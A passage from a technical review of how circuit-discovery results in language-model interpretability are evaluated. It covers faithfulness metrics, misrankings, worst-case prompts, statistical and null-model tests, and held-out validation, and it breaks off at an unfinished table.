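Some components, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, reduce the right answer's lead over the wrong one. Suppose the right answer is "Mary", and the supporting components add 6 logits to its lead while the opposing ones subtract 2.5, which leaves 3.5. A circuit with only the supporting components has a faithfulness of 6/3.5 = 1.71. One that keeps most of both groups, with contributions of 5.4 and −2.2, has a faithfulness of 3.2/3.5 = 0.91. A search for the highest ratio would choose the first circuit, even though it omits the opposing part of the mechanism.

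Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, trace this difficulty to two aims that both go by the name of faithfulness. Some researchers want the components that help the model do a task. Others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. Studies often mix the two, for instance by searching with one aim and scoring with the other. The benchmark therefore has two scores. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the edges, they are

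CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Higher is better for CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, while the best value for CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and join the points with straight lines. At the size of the two circuits above, the circuit without opposing components scores better on CPR (1.71 against 0.91), but the more complete circuit scores better on CMD (0.09 against 0.71).

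Mueller and colleagues consider both aims legitimate. They suggest CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour, and CMD for explaining the full algorithm, including cases where the behaviour is unwanted. The choice of metric can change which method scores best. Uniform Gradient Sampling, which learns a mask that preserves the model's behaviour, performs close to the leading methods on CMD but worse on CPR.

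CMD penalises overshooting, but errors on different prompts can still cancel if f is computed from averages over prompts. Circuit A has f = 1 and would add nothing to its method's CMD. The integral also gives most of its weight to large circuits, since half of the range of k lies above 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits fail completely up to 2% of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's on IOI in GPT-2 small. Someone who wants a circuit of a few hundred edges therefore needs to look at the individual points on the curve.

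### Connections that nobody selected

A faithfulness score can also be too high because the test includes edges that the search did not select. Suppose the model solves a task through the route prompt → X → output, and a search returns the edges prompt → X, X → Y and Y → output, where Y contributes nothing. If the researcher keeps only those three edges, X's signal never reaches the output and faithfulness is 0. If the researcher keeps X and Y with all their connections, the test also includes the edge X → output, which the search left out, and faithfulness is 1.

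The number of extra connections can be large. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known mechanisms. InterpBench's evaluator works with whole components. In one of the transformers, the known mechanism has 30 listed edges, but to reproduce what the evaluator computes, they had to keep every outgoing connection of each component, 587 edges in total.

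Mueller and colleagues deal with this by counting a component as all of its outgoing edges when they measure a circuit's size. A researcher can still test whole components, but the resulting circuit no longer counts as small. Testing by components does not always raise the score. The hand-found IOI circuit scored higher when Miller and colleagues tested it by edges, possibly because the extra connections included when testing by components also carry signals that oppose the answer.

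### Choosing between circuits of equal size

Geng and colleagues asked how often faithfulness picks the worse of two circuits that a researcher already has. They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit might preserve more behaviour simply by keeping more of the network. For each task they used 100 validation prompts to compute faithfulness, and 100 different test prompts to measure behaviour:

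- F is the average KL divergence between the model and the circuit on the validation prompts, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- Q is the share of answers on the test prompts for which the circuit, under resampling, agrees with the model, including where the model is wrong. For Greater-Than, Q is instead the share of answers that name a valid later year.

If circuit B has the higher Q and circuit W the higher F, then faithfulness has misranked the pair.

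They first compared hand-edited circuits, so that no discovery algorithm could be responsible for the misrankings. Starting from published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and acronyms, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with random others. When both F and Q used resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of pairs, depending on the task. When they switched F to zero ablation and left Q unchanged, the rate on Greater-Than rose from 4.4% to 53.4%. In those misranked pairs, the circuit rated more faithful scored an average of 25.5 percentage points lower on Q.

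Next, they ran four discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits found by the same method. One of the methods, Edge-SP, learns a mask over edges. The table gives the misranking rates for the same four tasks, with the average loss in Q among misranked pairs in brackets.

| Method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
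| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the metric did not help much. With resampling, and with all four methods pooled, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the difference in probabilities 17.6%. Sometimes all three metrics gave the worse circuit the higher score, so agreement among them does not guarantee a correct ranking.

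The losses in the first column are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three corrupted partners, which makes 300 answers per circuit, so a loss of one point is a difference of three answers. Some of these pairs might well reverse order on another 100 test prompts, so the rates of 13.2% to 24.4% probably reflect both flaws in the score and sampling error. Chance cannot explain the result for Greater-Than under zero ablation. A score unrelated to Q would misrank half of the pairs that are not tied, and this one misranked more than half of all pairs, by a wide margin on average.

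Q is itself a score under resampling, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers in this setting without containing the model's mechanism. In nine of the ten InterpBench models they used, circuits from EAP-IG had a higher average Q than the known mechanism, and in the tenth the two were equal. Q therefore cannot be used to identify the true circuit.

In the table's columns for mean and zero ablation, F and Q use different replacement values, and since the ablation partly determines the task, we should expect some disagreement. The 53.4% shows that zero ablation and resampling favour different circuits on Greater-Than, but it does not show that resampling is right. In the first column, F and Q use the same replacement values, but F is computed from the whole probability distribution and Q only from the top answer. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability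 of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. A circuit that reverses these numbers has a KL divergence of only 0.003 but gives the wrong answer. A circuit that gives "Mary" 0.95 and "John" 0.05 has a divergence of 0.77 but gives the right answer. The first circuit scores better on faithfulness and the second on Q, and it is not obvious that Q's ranking is the better one.

Geng and colleagues also tested a possible cause of these misrankings, which they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces the signals outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unusual inputs, and one circuit may perform better than another on these inputs for reasons unrelated to the model's normal operation. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery results and the comparisons with reference circuits. In each pair, the error appeared on both validation and test prompts, and the circuit ranked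 first by F had a Q at least half a point lower. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections, in the same places for both circuits, and checked whether ranking by F now put the circuit with the higher Q first.

Restoration corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases. Because they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, they counted a success only if the same restoration also corrected the ranking on the test prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where signals enter a component, typically a single one, was enough. Restoration corrected 49 of the 50 pairs that F had misranked under resampling, so even signals from real prompts can distort the comparison.

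This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the misrankings, at least in these selected cases. It would be stronger if the main results also reported how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may give the circuit information it could not compute itself, so restoration cannot simply be adopted as a better score.

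### Worst-case prompts

An average can also hide a small group of prompts on which a circuit fails badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in the hand-found circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between model and circuit for all million pairs.

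| Task | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The worst IOI prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In six of the ten worst pairs, the gift was a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when romantic objects are involved. But the other four gifts were basketballs. In all ten pairs, the right answer is a woman's name, and the names in the corrupted prompt are typically men's, so information about gender that travels outside the circuit might explain some of these failures.

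For Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called "file". In most of them the circuit predicted "file", although the word did not occur in the clean prompt. The Greater-Than circuit did better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

These tests were harsh, because the corrupted prompt could differ from the clean one in its place and object as well as its names. With the original pairing, in which only the names differ, the average divergence for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The paper defends the harsher version by arguing that the published account of IOI gives no role to the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. One could reply, following Geng and colleagues, that foreign signals may disrupt a circuit even if the task does not depend on them. But even with the original pairing,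 the worst case had a divergence of nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the average. On the worst prompts, the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or took a name from the corrupted prompt.

The worst of a million pairs is a real failure that would recur on every run, so luck does not inflate it as it can inflate the score of the best of a thousand circuits. But the maximum gives little information about how common failures are, and it can only rise as one tests more pairs. A high percentile is more informative. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 1,050 independent pairs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to serve as an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. They also propose using such measures in the search itself, which might give more robust circuits but would mean that the search also optimises worst-case performance.

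### Reproducing the model's mistakes

A circuit can get a better faithfulness score by answering correctly where the model fails. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 prompts correctly, by 3.6 logits each, and gets the last one wrong by 0.5. A circuit that is right by 3.6 logits on all 100 has a faithfulness of 1.01. Another circuit that reproduces 90% of the model's preference on every prompt, including the mistake, has a faithfulness of only 0.90. The first circuit scores better whether the goal is the highest ratio or the ratio closest to 1, but it cannot explain the model's mistake.

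In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separating prompts the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit and circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning reproduced 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Choosing at random between the two names would reproduce half the errors. The hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15.2% of the errors. The Edge Pruning circuits had the highest faithfulness, 1.486, and reproduced the fewest errors.

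All three automated methods used KL divergence from the model, which rewards a circuit for copying the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Errors made up only about 1% of the IOI prompts used for discovery, so they had little influence on the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of them instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity is not the only cause, because a gap also appeared on a set of hard science questions, where Gemma-2 got 38% of the discovery examples wrong. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of its correct answers and 54.4% of its errors.

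A less worrying explanation is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers chosen by similarly small margins. This removed the gap for Llama-3.1 on the hard science questions, where a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 46.7% of these correct answers and 54.9% of the errors. On IOI, gaps remained for every circuit they tested. The problem is also not universal, since one EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers.

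Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would make the hand-found IOI circuit reproduce the model's errors, specifying the word position at which each head should be active. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the original 26 heads. On 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the wrong name, by an amount that lost the same number of correct answers, reproduced 20.4%. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong, although they make the circuit much less compact.

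Part of that information concerns the object. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object's position with what they would have read if the gift had been a snack. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had newly reproduced the model's errors. Most of these corrections disappeared when the researchers held fixed the output of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, so the object seems to act largely through heads that were already in the hand-found circuit. This fits the earlier evidence from kisses and necklaces that the gift affects which name GPT-2 small predicts. Maximising the average logit difference does not favour keeping connections whose main effect is to make the model wrong on fewer than 1% of prompts.

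## Comparison with random circuits and random networks

A faithfulness of 0.6 is hard to interpret without knowing what a circuit unrelated to the task would score. Wu and Barez found that random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and so do the complements of the circuits they discovered. These scores are above 0 because the metric cannot be negative, so when a useless circuit comes close to the model's output on a few questions by chance, no negative scores on other questions cancel the gain. The faithfulness of about 0.6 that they report on MMLU is therefore roughly 0.45 above chance.

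To get a baseline for what chance alone yields, researchers run the method on a null model, which is a random circuit or a network known to lack the mechanism. A significant result means that this null model would rarely score so well, but a different one might.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on how models explain their own answers, shows how much the choice of null model matters. It tests a direction in a model's activations that seems to carry a cue by comparing it with other directions. One null model is a random direction with the same statistics as real activations, which tests whether any typical direction would affect the output. Another is a direction refitted to shuffled training labels, which tests whether the fitting procedure could produce the effect without information about the cue. A direction could easily beat random directions and still do no better than one fitted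 to shuffled labels. Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits is like using the random direction, because the random circuits have not been through a search.

### Five tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced the first full set of statistical tests for circuits. In the table, M is the full model, C the circuit, C̄ its complement and R a random circuit. For IOI, the task score s is the logit difference on a prompt. F is the average squared difference between two task scores, so a lower F means a more faithful circuit. δ(e) is the change in task score from removing edge e.

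| Test | Null hypothesis | In symbols | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on about half of the prompts | ½ − ε < P(s_C > s_M) < ½ + ε | the data do not reject it |
| Independence | The complement's scores are unrelated to the model's | s_C̄ ⊥ s_M | the data do not reject it |
| Minimality | Removing this edge usually matters more than removing a superfluous one | P(δ(e) > δ(superfluous edge)) > q | the data do not reject it for any edge |
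| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than less than a share q of random circuits | P(F(M, C) < F(M, R)) < q | the data reject it |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most a share q of the time | P(F(M, C̄) > F(M, R̄)) ≤ q | the data reject it |

Shi and colleagues set q to 0.9, ε to 0.1 and the significance level to 0.05. They call the top three tests idealised because the null hypothesis describes a perfect circuit. A circuit passes these tests unless there is enough evidence against it, so it can pass merely because there are too few prompts to expose its faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens in the equivalence and independence tests. The sufficiency and partial necessity tests instead require evidence in the circuit's favour before it passes.

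The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference. In the earlier cancellation example, the model's logit difference was 4 on every prompt. Circuit A, which scores 7 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, would pass perfectly. Circuit B, which scores 3.6 on every prompt, would fail because it never outscores the model.

The minimality test needs a sample of superfluous edges for comparison, but nobody knows in advance which edges are superfluous. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from the prompt to the output, assume that it contributes nothing, and measure the effect of removing one of its new edges. They repeat this 10,000 times for the larger circuits and 1,000 times for the others. An edge of the real circuit counts as unnecessary if the effect of removing it is not significantly larger than these effects, after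 a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested. They suggest this comparison could also give a principled value for ACDC's threshold τ. The minimality test still removes edges one at a time, so it can wrongly classify interchangeable edges as unnecessary.

The tests for sufficiency and partial necessity use 100 random circuits, each built by adding random paths until it reaches the required size. At these settings, a circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass.

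### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled with Tracr and four from trained transformers. The trained ones perform IOI, Greater-Than, Python documentation and induction (continuing a sequence that occurred earlier in the text). The compiled circuits passed all three idealised tests. However, they pass the equivalence test by design, because their scores are identical to the model's and the test cannot handle ties.

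None of the other four circuits passed the equivalence test. They outscored the model on 3% (induction) to 24% (IOI) of prompts. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits also failed the other two idealised tests, while the induction circuit passed both. The paper is inconsistent about the Python documentation circuit. The main text counts it as minimal, but an appendix counts only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and finds that fewer than half of the documentation circuit's edges can be distinguished from superfluous ones.

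The induction circuit's success is less impressive because Conmy and colleagues found the circuit with zero ablation, presumably using ACDC, and Shi and colleagues also tested it with zero ablation. ACDC removes every edge whose individual effect is small, so its circuits should do well on a test for such edges. The independence result is also hard to interpret. The measure of dependence between the complement's scores and the model's was 0.001 for both induction, which passed, and IOI, which failed. For Greater-Than it rounded to 0.000, yet that circuit failed most clearly. The verdict evidently depends on both the strength of the dependence and how precisely it is measured.

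Shi and colleagues removed edges from the hand-found circuits, starting with the least important, and could delete about 50% of the Greater-Than circuit and 20% of the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. An automated method that correctly leaves out these edges will score lower when researchers compare its output with the hand-found circuits.

All four circuits were significantly more faithful than much larger random circuits. For IOI and Greater-Than, this held even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. But a random circuit that includes each edge with a probability of 0.9 has only about a 0.08% chance (0.9^68) of including all of a given set of 68 edges. Shi and colleagues use this to make a more precise prediction, that if a circuit contains exactly what the task needs, random circuits should match its faithfulness about as often as they contain it. The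 induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the Python documentation circuit did.

In the partial-necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, the Python documentation circuit no longer passed. On IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model by replacing every signal with its value on the corrupted prompt. This may be because a fully corrupted model favours neither "Mary" nor "John", while a partly corrupted one can favour "John", which is further from the original behaviour. The anomaly disappeared under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

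### Easy and hard random circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 ACDC circuits with 100 random sets of equally many edges, and every circuit beat all 100. This suggests that the comparison is easy to win. A random set of edges usually contains no complete path from the prompt to the output. Based on a count of the possible paths, 68 random edges in GPT-2 small would include a complete path less than 1% of the time. A set without one performs exactly like the empty circuit, so beating it shows only that the discovered circuit is better than an empty one. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by building their random circuits from complete paths.

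Researchers can make the comparison stricter by matching more properties. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, looked for attention heads in Pythia-410M that respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. They selected heads using artificial strings of repeated symbols, then ablated eight of them while the model read short reports and judged which of two states had more support. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points, so neither the number of heads nor their depth explains the difference. They used none of the natural-language prompts to select the heads, so chance patterns in those prompts could not have influenced the selection.

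Comparing a selected head with a random one is informative only if each ablation removes the head it targets. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that one natural way to code a head ablation is to zero part of the attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together. This removes a little of every head, so it doesn't properly test either the selected head or its random control.

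### Comparing the best with the best

The main limitation of the sufficiency test is that it compares a circuit selected by a search with random circuits that were not selected. Suppose a network has no mechanism for a task, and a program scores 10,000 random circuits on some prompts and keeps the best. A researcher then draws 100 more random circuits and scores them on the same prompts. Each of the 10,100 circuits is equally likely to score highest, so the circuit the program kept has a 10,000/10,100, or about 99%, chance of beating all 100 new ones. It would then pass the test even though it is also a random circuit.

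The test is correct in this case, since the winner is more faithful on these prompts than most random circuits. The mistake is to conclude that chance cannot explain its score. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) come close to this mistake in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*. They took the most faithful circuit their program found for each of three tasks, including versions at different levels of detail, and compared it with unselected random circuits. For IOI and Greater-Than, it was more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model, which they take as evidence that its faithfulness is "not due to random chance". They sampled the random circuits ten times. If this means ten circuits of each size, the p-value would be 0.8^10, or about 0.11, even if the chosen circuit were more faithful than all ten.

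A fair comparison gives the null model the same search:

1. Create data or a network without the mechanism, for example by shuffling labels or randomising weights.
2. Run the whole search on it, including any tuning and the final choice among candidates.
3. Record the winner's score.
4. Repeat this B times and count how many null winners score at least as high as the real one. If there are c of them, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1).

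*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a paper from outside interpretability, measures how much repeating the search can matter. It shuffles the labels of a study's participants many times and scores a prediction method on each shuffled dataset. When the method is fixed in advance, 5% of the scores exceed 0.676. When the method is selected again for each shuffle, this cut-off rises to 0.715. A score of 0.70 would therefore be significant against the first cut-off but not the second.

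Li and colleagues ran a null test of this kind on sets of heads, though not on circuits of edges. They paired strings containing 50 Bs and 150 Cs with strings containing 150 Bs and 50 Cs, and measured how the counts changed the model's preference between two answer words. In each of 99 trials, they swapped the "many Bs" and "few Bs" labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeated the entire selection, from ranking the heads to assembling a set of at most 12. No null set matched the real set's score of 2.69, so p = 0.01, the lowest value possible with 99 trials. They could test only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the other three produce the same string every time, leaving no distinct pairs to shuffle.

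This test is better than a comparison with unselected heads, but it is easier to pass than it looks. The score measures how much of the count effect the heads account for, in logits, so it cannot exceed the size of the effect. With 96 pairs, swapping labels at random typically shrinks the effect to about a tenth of its size, so every null set can only score low. A set that captured only half of the real effect would probably also have beaten all 99 null sets. The result shows that the search does not produce effects this large from noise, but it gives little evidence that these are the right heads. Dividing the score by the size of the effect would put the real and null sets on the same scale, but Li and colleagues avoid this because the effect is close to zero after the swaps.

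Repeating a search 99 times would take about 35 minutes with EAP, three days with Edge Pruning and three weeks with ACDC, based on the times that Bhaskar and colleagues measured on 200 IOI prompts.

### Searching a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes randomising the network instead of the labels. Researchers would run the same method on many copies of the architecture with random weights and compute the p-value from the formula above. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, which is below 0.05.

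The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. In the random BERT described earlier, a probe classified film reviews better than chance even on reviews it had not trained on, so held-out data did not expose the problem. The paper then compares a trained BERT with 100 random ones. For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained network beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random networks.

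One objection is that random layers scramble the information that identifies each input word but don't destroy it. Since most words have a usual part of speech, a probe can recover a good deal of grammar from a network that has learned none. The paper accepts this and warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. A comparison with random networks measures what training has added, so it suits the claim that a network computes something but is too strict for the claim that the information is present.

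A random network raises a further difficulty in circuit discovery, because faithfulness compares a circuit with its own network. A random network also responds differently to "John" and "Sally", though arbitrarily, so a circuit that reproduces this response describes the network correctly and is not a false discovery. Comparing how many edges the circuits need would be informative, since a trained network might concentrate the behaviour in far fewer edges. Researchers could also drop faithfulness and search the random network for a circuit that performs the task itself. Finding one would show that the search can create a behaviour the network never had.

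Searches over individual weights can find subnetworks that perform a task even in a random network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image-recognition network with random weights and trained only a mask that selects which weights to keep. The resulting network classified images about as well as a smaller network trained in the ordinary way. It also worked on new images, so the result was not luck with a particular sample. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021), by Cao, Sanh and Rush, is more reassuring. It found that masks over a language model's weights did worse than ordinary probes on random models and better on trained ones.

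A mask over edges has much less freedom, with about 32,000 choices in GPT-2 small instead of millions, but this can still be enough to fit a small dataset. If each of the roughly 10^210 circuits of 68 edges picked one of the two names at random, about 10^150 of them would answer 200 IOI prompts perfectly. With 1,000 prompts, one would expect none. Real circuits do not answer at random, and their answers to similar sentences will be similar, so these figures show only that small discovery sets leave room for circuits to fit them by chance. Also, no program searches all of these circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that Méloux and colleagues found explanations for random networks in the tiny networks where an exhaustive search is possible.

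The paper also suggests less drastic null models, which keep part of what the network has learned. Each supports a different conclusion.

| Null network | What a better result from the trained network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training matters in some way |
| Trained word embeddings, all later layers random | The later layers add to what the words alone provide |
| One block of layers random | Training of that block matters |
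| One layer's activations randomly rotated | The particular directions in that layer matter |
| A checkpoint from earlier in training | The result depends on something learned since then |

The most demanding comparison network for a circuit may be a checkpoint from just before the model learned the task. That checkpoint already handles ordinary English, so if a search finds a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in it that is as good as the one in the trained model, the search is probably not detecting a mechanism for IOI.

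### MechRL's three checks

*MechRL* applies three simpler checks to circuits found by a reinforcement learning agent, partly to rule out reward hacking. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it cuts up to 30 edges, cuts all the remaining edges out of one component, or stops. Its reward is the change in

(1 − k/3000) − 5 · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness based on KL divergence, and τ is here a target for faithfulness. Cutting 30 edges earns 0.01, so once f is at the target, the cut pays only if f falls by less than 0.002. After training on variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Python documentation, the agent searched for circuits for seven new behaviours without further training. For each one, it ran sixteen times and the most faithful circuit won. The winners had between 480 and 1,175 edges.

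The recovery check counts how many of the components named in earlier studies appear in the agent's circuit. Six of the behaviours had such a list, and the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 listed components. This result needs a baseline before it can count as strong independent evidence. Every attention head in GPT-2 small has more than 400 edges, so a random set of 480 edges would include at least one edge from almost every head. If one edge is enough for a component to count as recovered, a random set would also pass the check. The agent's edges are probably concentrated in fewer components than a random set's, and the result would be persuasive if the circuits contained few components besides the known ones.

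The necessity check removes the circuit from the full model. Faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04, about the same as with every edge cut. Shi and colleagues' results show that such a drop is hard to interpret without knowing what other removals would do. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger check, which removes the discovered circuit and then repeats the search on what is left. In four models, the best circuit EAP-IG found in the remainder had a faithfulness below 0.001. This result may be compatible with Chen and colleagues' nearly disjoint IOI circuits, because even those seemed to share a small core that the search needed. A different search method might also find a circuit that EAP-IG missed.

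To test specificity, *MechRL* replaces the agent's circuit with a random one of equal size, whose faithfulness was 0.00 for all seven behaviours. The agent's circuit was the best of sixteen, while the random one was not selected, but random scores were so close to zero that picking the best of sixteen would hardly have helped. The test rules out that any circuit of this size would do, which is again an easy comparison. A harder one compares the agent's circuits with the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The agent's circuits were at least as faithful for nine of ten behaviours, three of which came from its training set, so the agent does more than copy the ranking it started from.

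ACDC is an even stricter baseline. It reached a faithfulness of 0.90 on IOI with 211 edges, while the agent used 1,123 edges to reach 0.96. The specificity check cannot detect unnecessary edges, because a circuit with hundreds of them beats a random circuit just as easily as one without them.

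## Held-out validation: what unseen prompts can and cannot show

Researchers test how much a circuit's score depends on the prompts used to find it by keeping other prompts out of the search and testing the circuit on them afterwards. Random baselines don't measure this dependence, only how well a circuit could score by chance.

Held-out validation guards against circular analysis, a mistake that Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in neuroscience in 2009. An analysis is circular if it selects something for its high score on a set of data and then presents the same score as evidence. Suppose a program ranks edges by their effect on 600 prompts. A chance pattern in those prompts can push an edge into the circuit and then raise the circuit's faithfulness on the same prompts. The pattern would recur in an independent sample only by chance.

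### Three sets of prompts

One extra set of prompts would be enough if nobody made any choices after the search. Usually somebody still has to choose the circuit's size, or pick one of several methods, and the prompts used for that choice are no longer neutral. Hence the split into three:

1. Divide the prompts before running anything. Keep each clean prompt together with its corrupted partners and near copies, so that no sentence appears in two sets.
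2. Score the edges on the discovery set.
3. Build circuits of several sizes, perhaps with several methods, compare them on the selection set and choose one.
4. Measure the chosen circuit on the test set once, and report that score whatever it is.

The winner's score in step 3 is too high for the same reason that the best score among a thousand circuits is too high. Step 4 replaces it with an unbiased score.

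Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, split 1,000 prompts this way, with 600 for discovery, 200 for selection and 200 for testing. A test set of 200 gives a fairly rough score. In another experiment with test sets of this size, they resampled each set twice and compared the circuit's faithfulness on the two resamples. For a typical set, the two scores were within 0.056 of each other 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of error of about ±0.04 for a single score. For the noisiest set, the margin was about ±0.15.

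Some studies use only two sets of prompts. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* looks for the circuit a model uses to determine whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while its corrupted partner, "The victim was blinded by the", calls for a thing or an event. The study used EAP-IG to rank the edges of four models on 500 such pairs, leaving 3,800 to 4,234 pairs per model for evaluation. It then selected the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 on the held-out pairs, and reported a faithfulness of 0.86 to 0.92 on those same pairs.

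The study has no untouched test set. The resulting bias is probably tiny, because the study compared only a few dozen circuit sizes on thousands of pairs. But the selection rule guarantees a score above 0.85, so reaching that score is not a finding. The search's result is the number of connections needed to reach it, which ranges from 1,342 in GPT-2 small to 16,806 in Llama-3.2-3B.

### How a test set wears out

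Step 4 uses the test set only once because each look at it can influence the next decision. Suppose a researcher tries 40 small changes to a circuit, none of which affects its true faithfulness, and each shifts the measured test score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.005. Keeping only the changes that raise the score adds about 0.002 to it per attempt on average, or 0.08 after all 40. If the researcher had instead fixed 40 complete circuits in advance, each with a measurement error of 0.005, the best score would be too high by only about 0.011. Accepting or rejecting each of the 40 changes amounts to choosing among 2^40 circuits, about a trillion, using only 40 tests.

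In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. Researchers may query the held-out data only through a program, which compares each score on the discovery data with the score on the held-out data. If the two scores are close, the program returns the discovery score, so the researcher learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. For a task like IOI, it is simpler to generate new prompts when the old ones have been reused too often, though this isn't possible with a fixed collection of exam questions.

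MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses a more familiar safeguard, a private test set. Anyone can download the discovery prompts, a validation set for tuning and a separate public test set. To get a score on the private set, users upload either their edge scores or nine circuits of different sizes, and the benchmark's server evaluates them. Repeated uploads would still make the private set less useful as a held-out test, but nobody can run a search on it directly.

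### A thousand prompts from one template

Even a test set that nobody has used may be nearly identical to the discovery set. For example, if 1,000 IOI prompts all use the template "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", with the two names drawn from a list of 100, then 10 of the 13 words are the same in every prompt.

If 600 prompts are randomly assigned to the discovery set, each name appears in about 12 of them, so the search has already seen practically every name in the test set. The only new feature of the test prompts is the ordered pair of names, which is new in about 94% of them. A small gap between the discovery and test scores therefore shows that the circuit does not depend on particular pairings. It does not show whether the circuit works for names outside the list, for a sentence with a necklace in place of the apple, or for one where John comes before Mary.

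Holding out names takes little extra effort. With 80 names for discovery and selection and 20 for testing, the test names still form 380 ordered pairs. The other tests in the table are harder for the circuit to pass.

| What is new in the test | What a good score makes unlikely |
|---|---|
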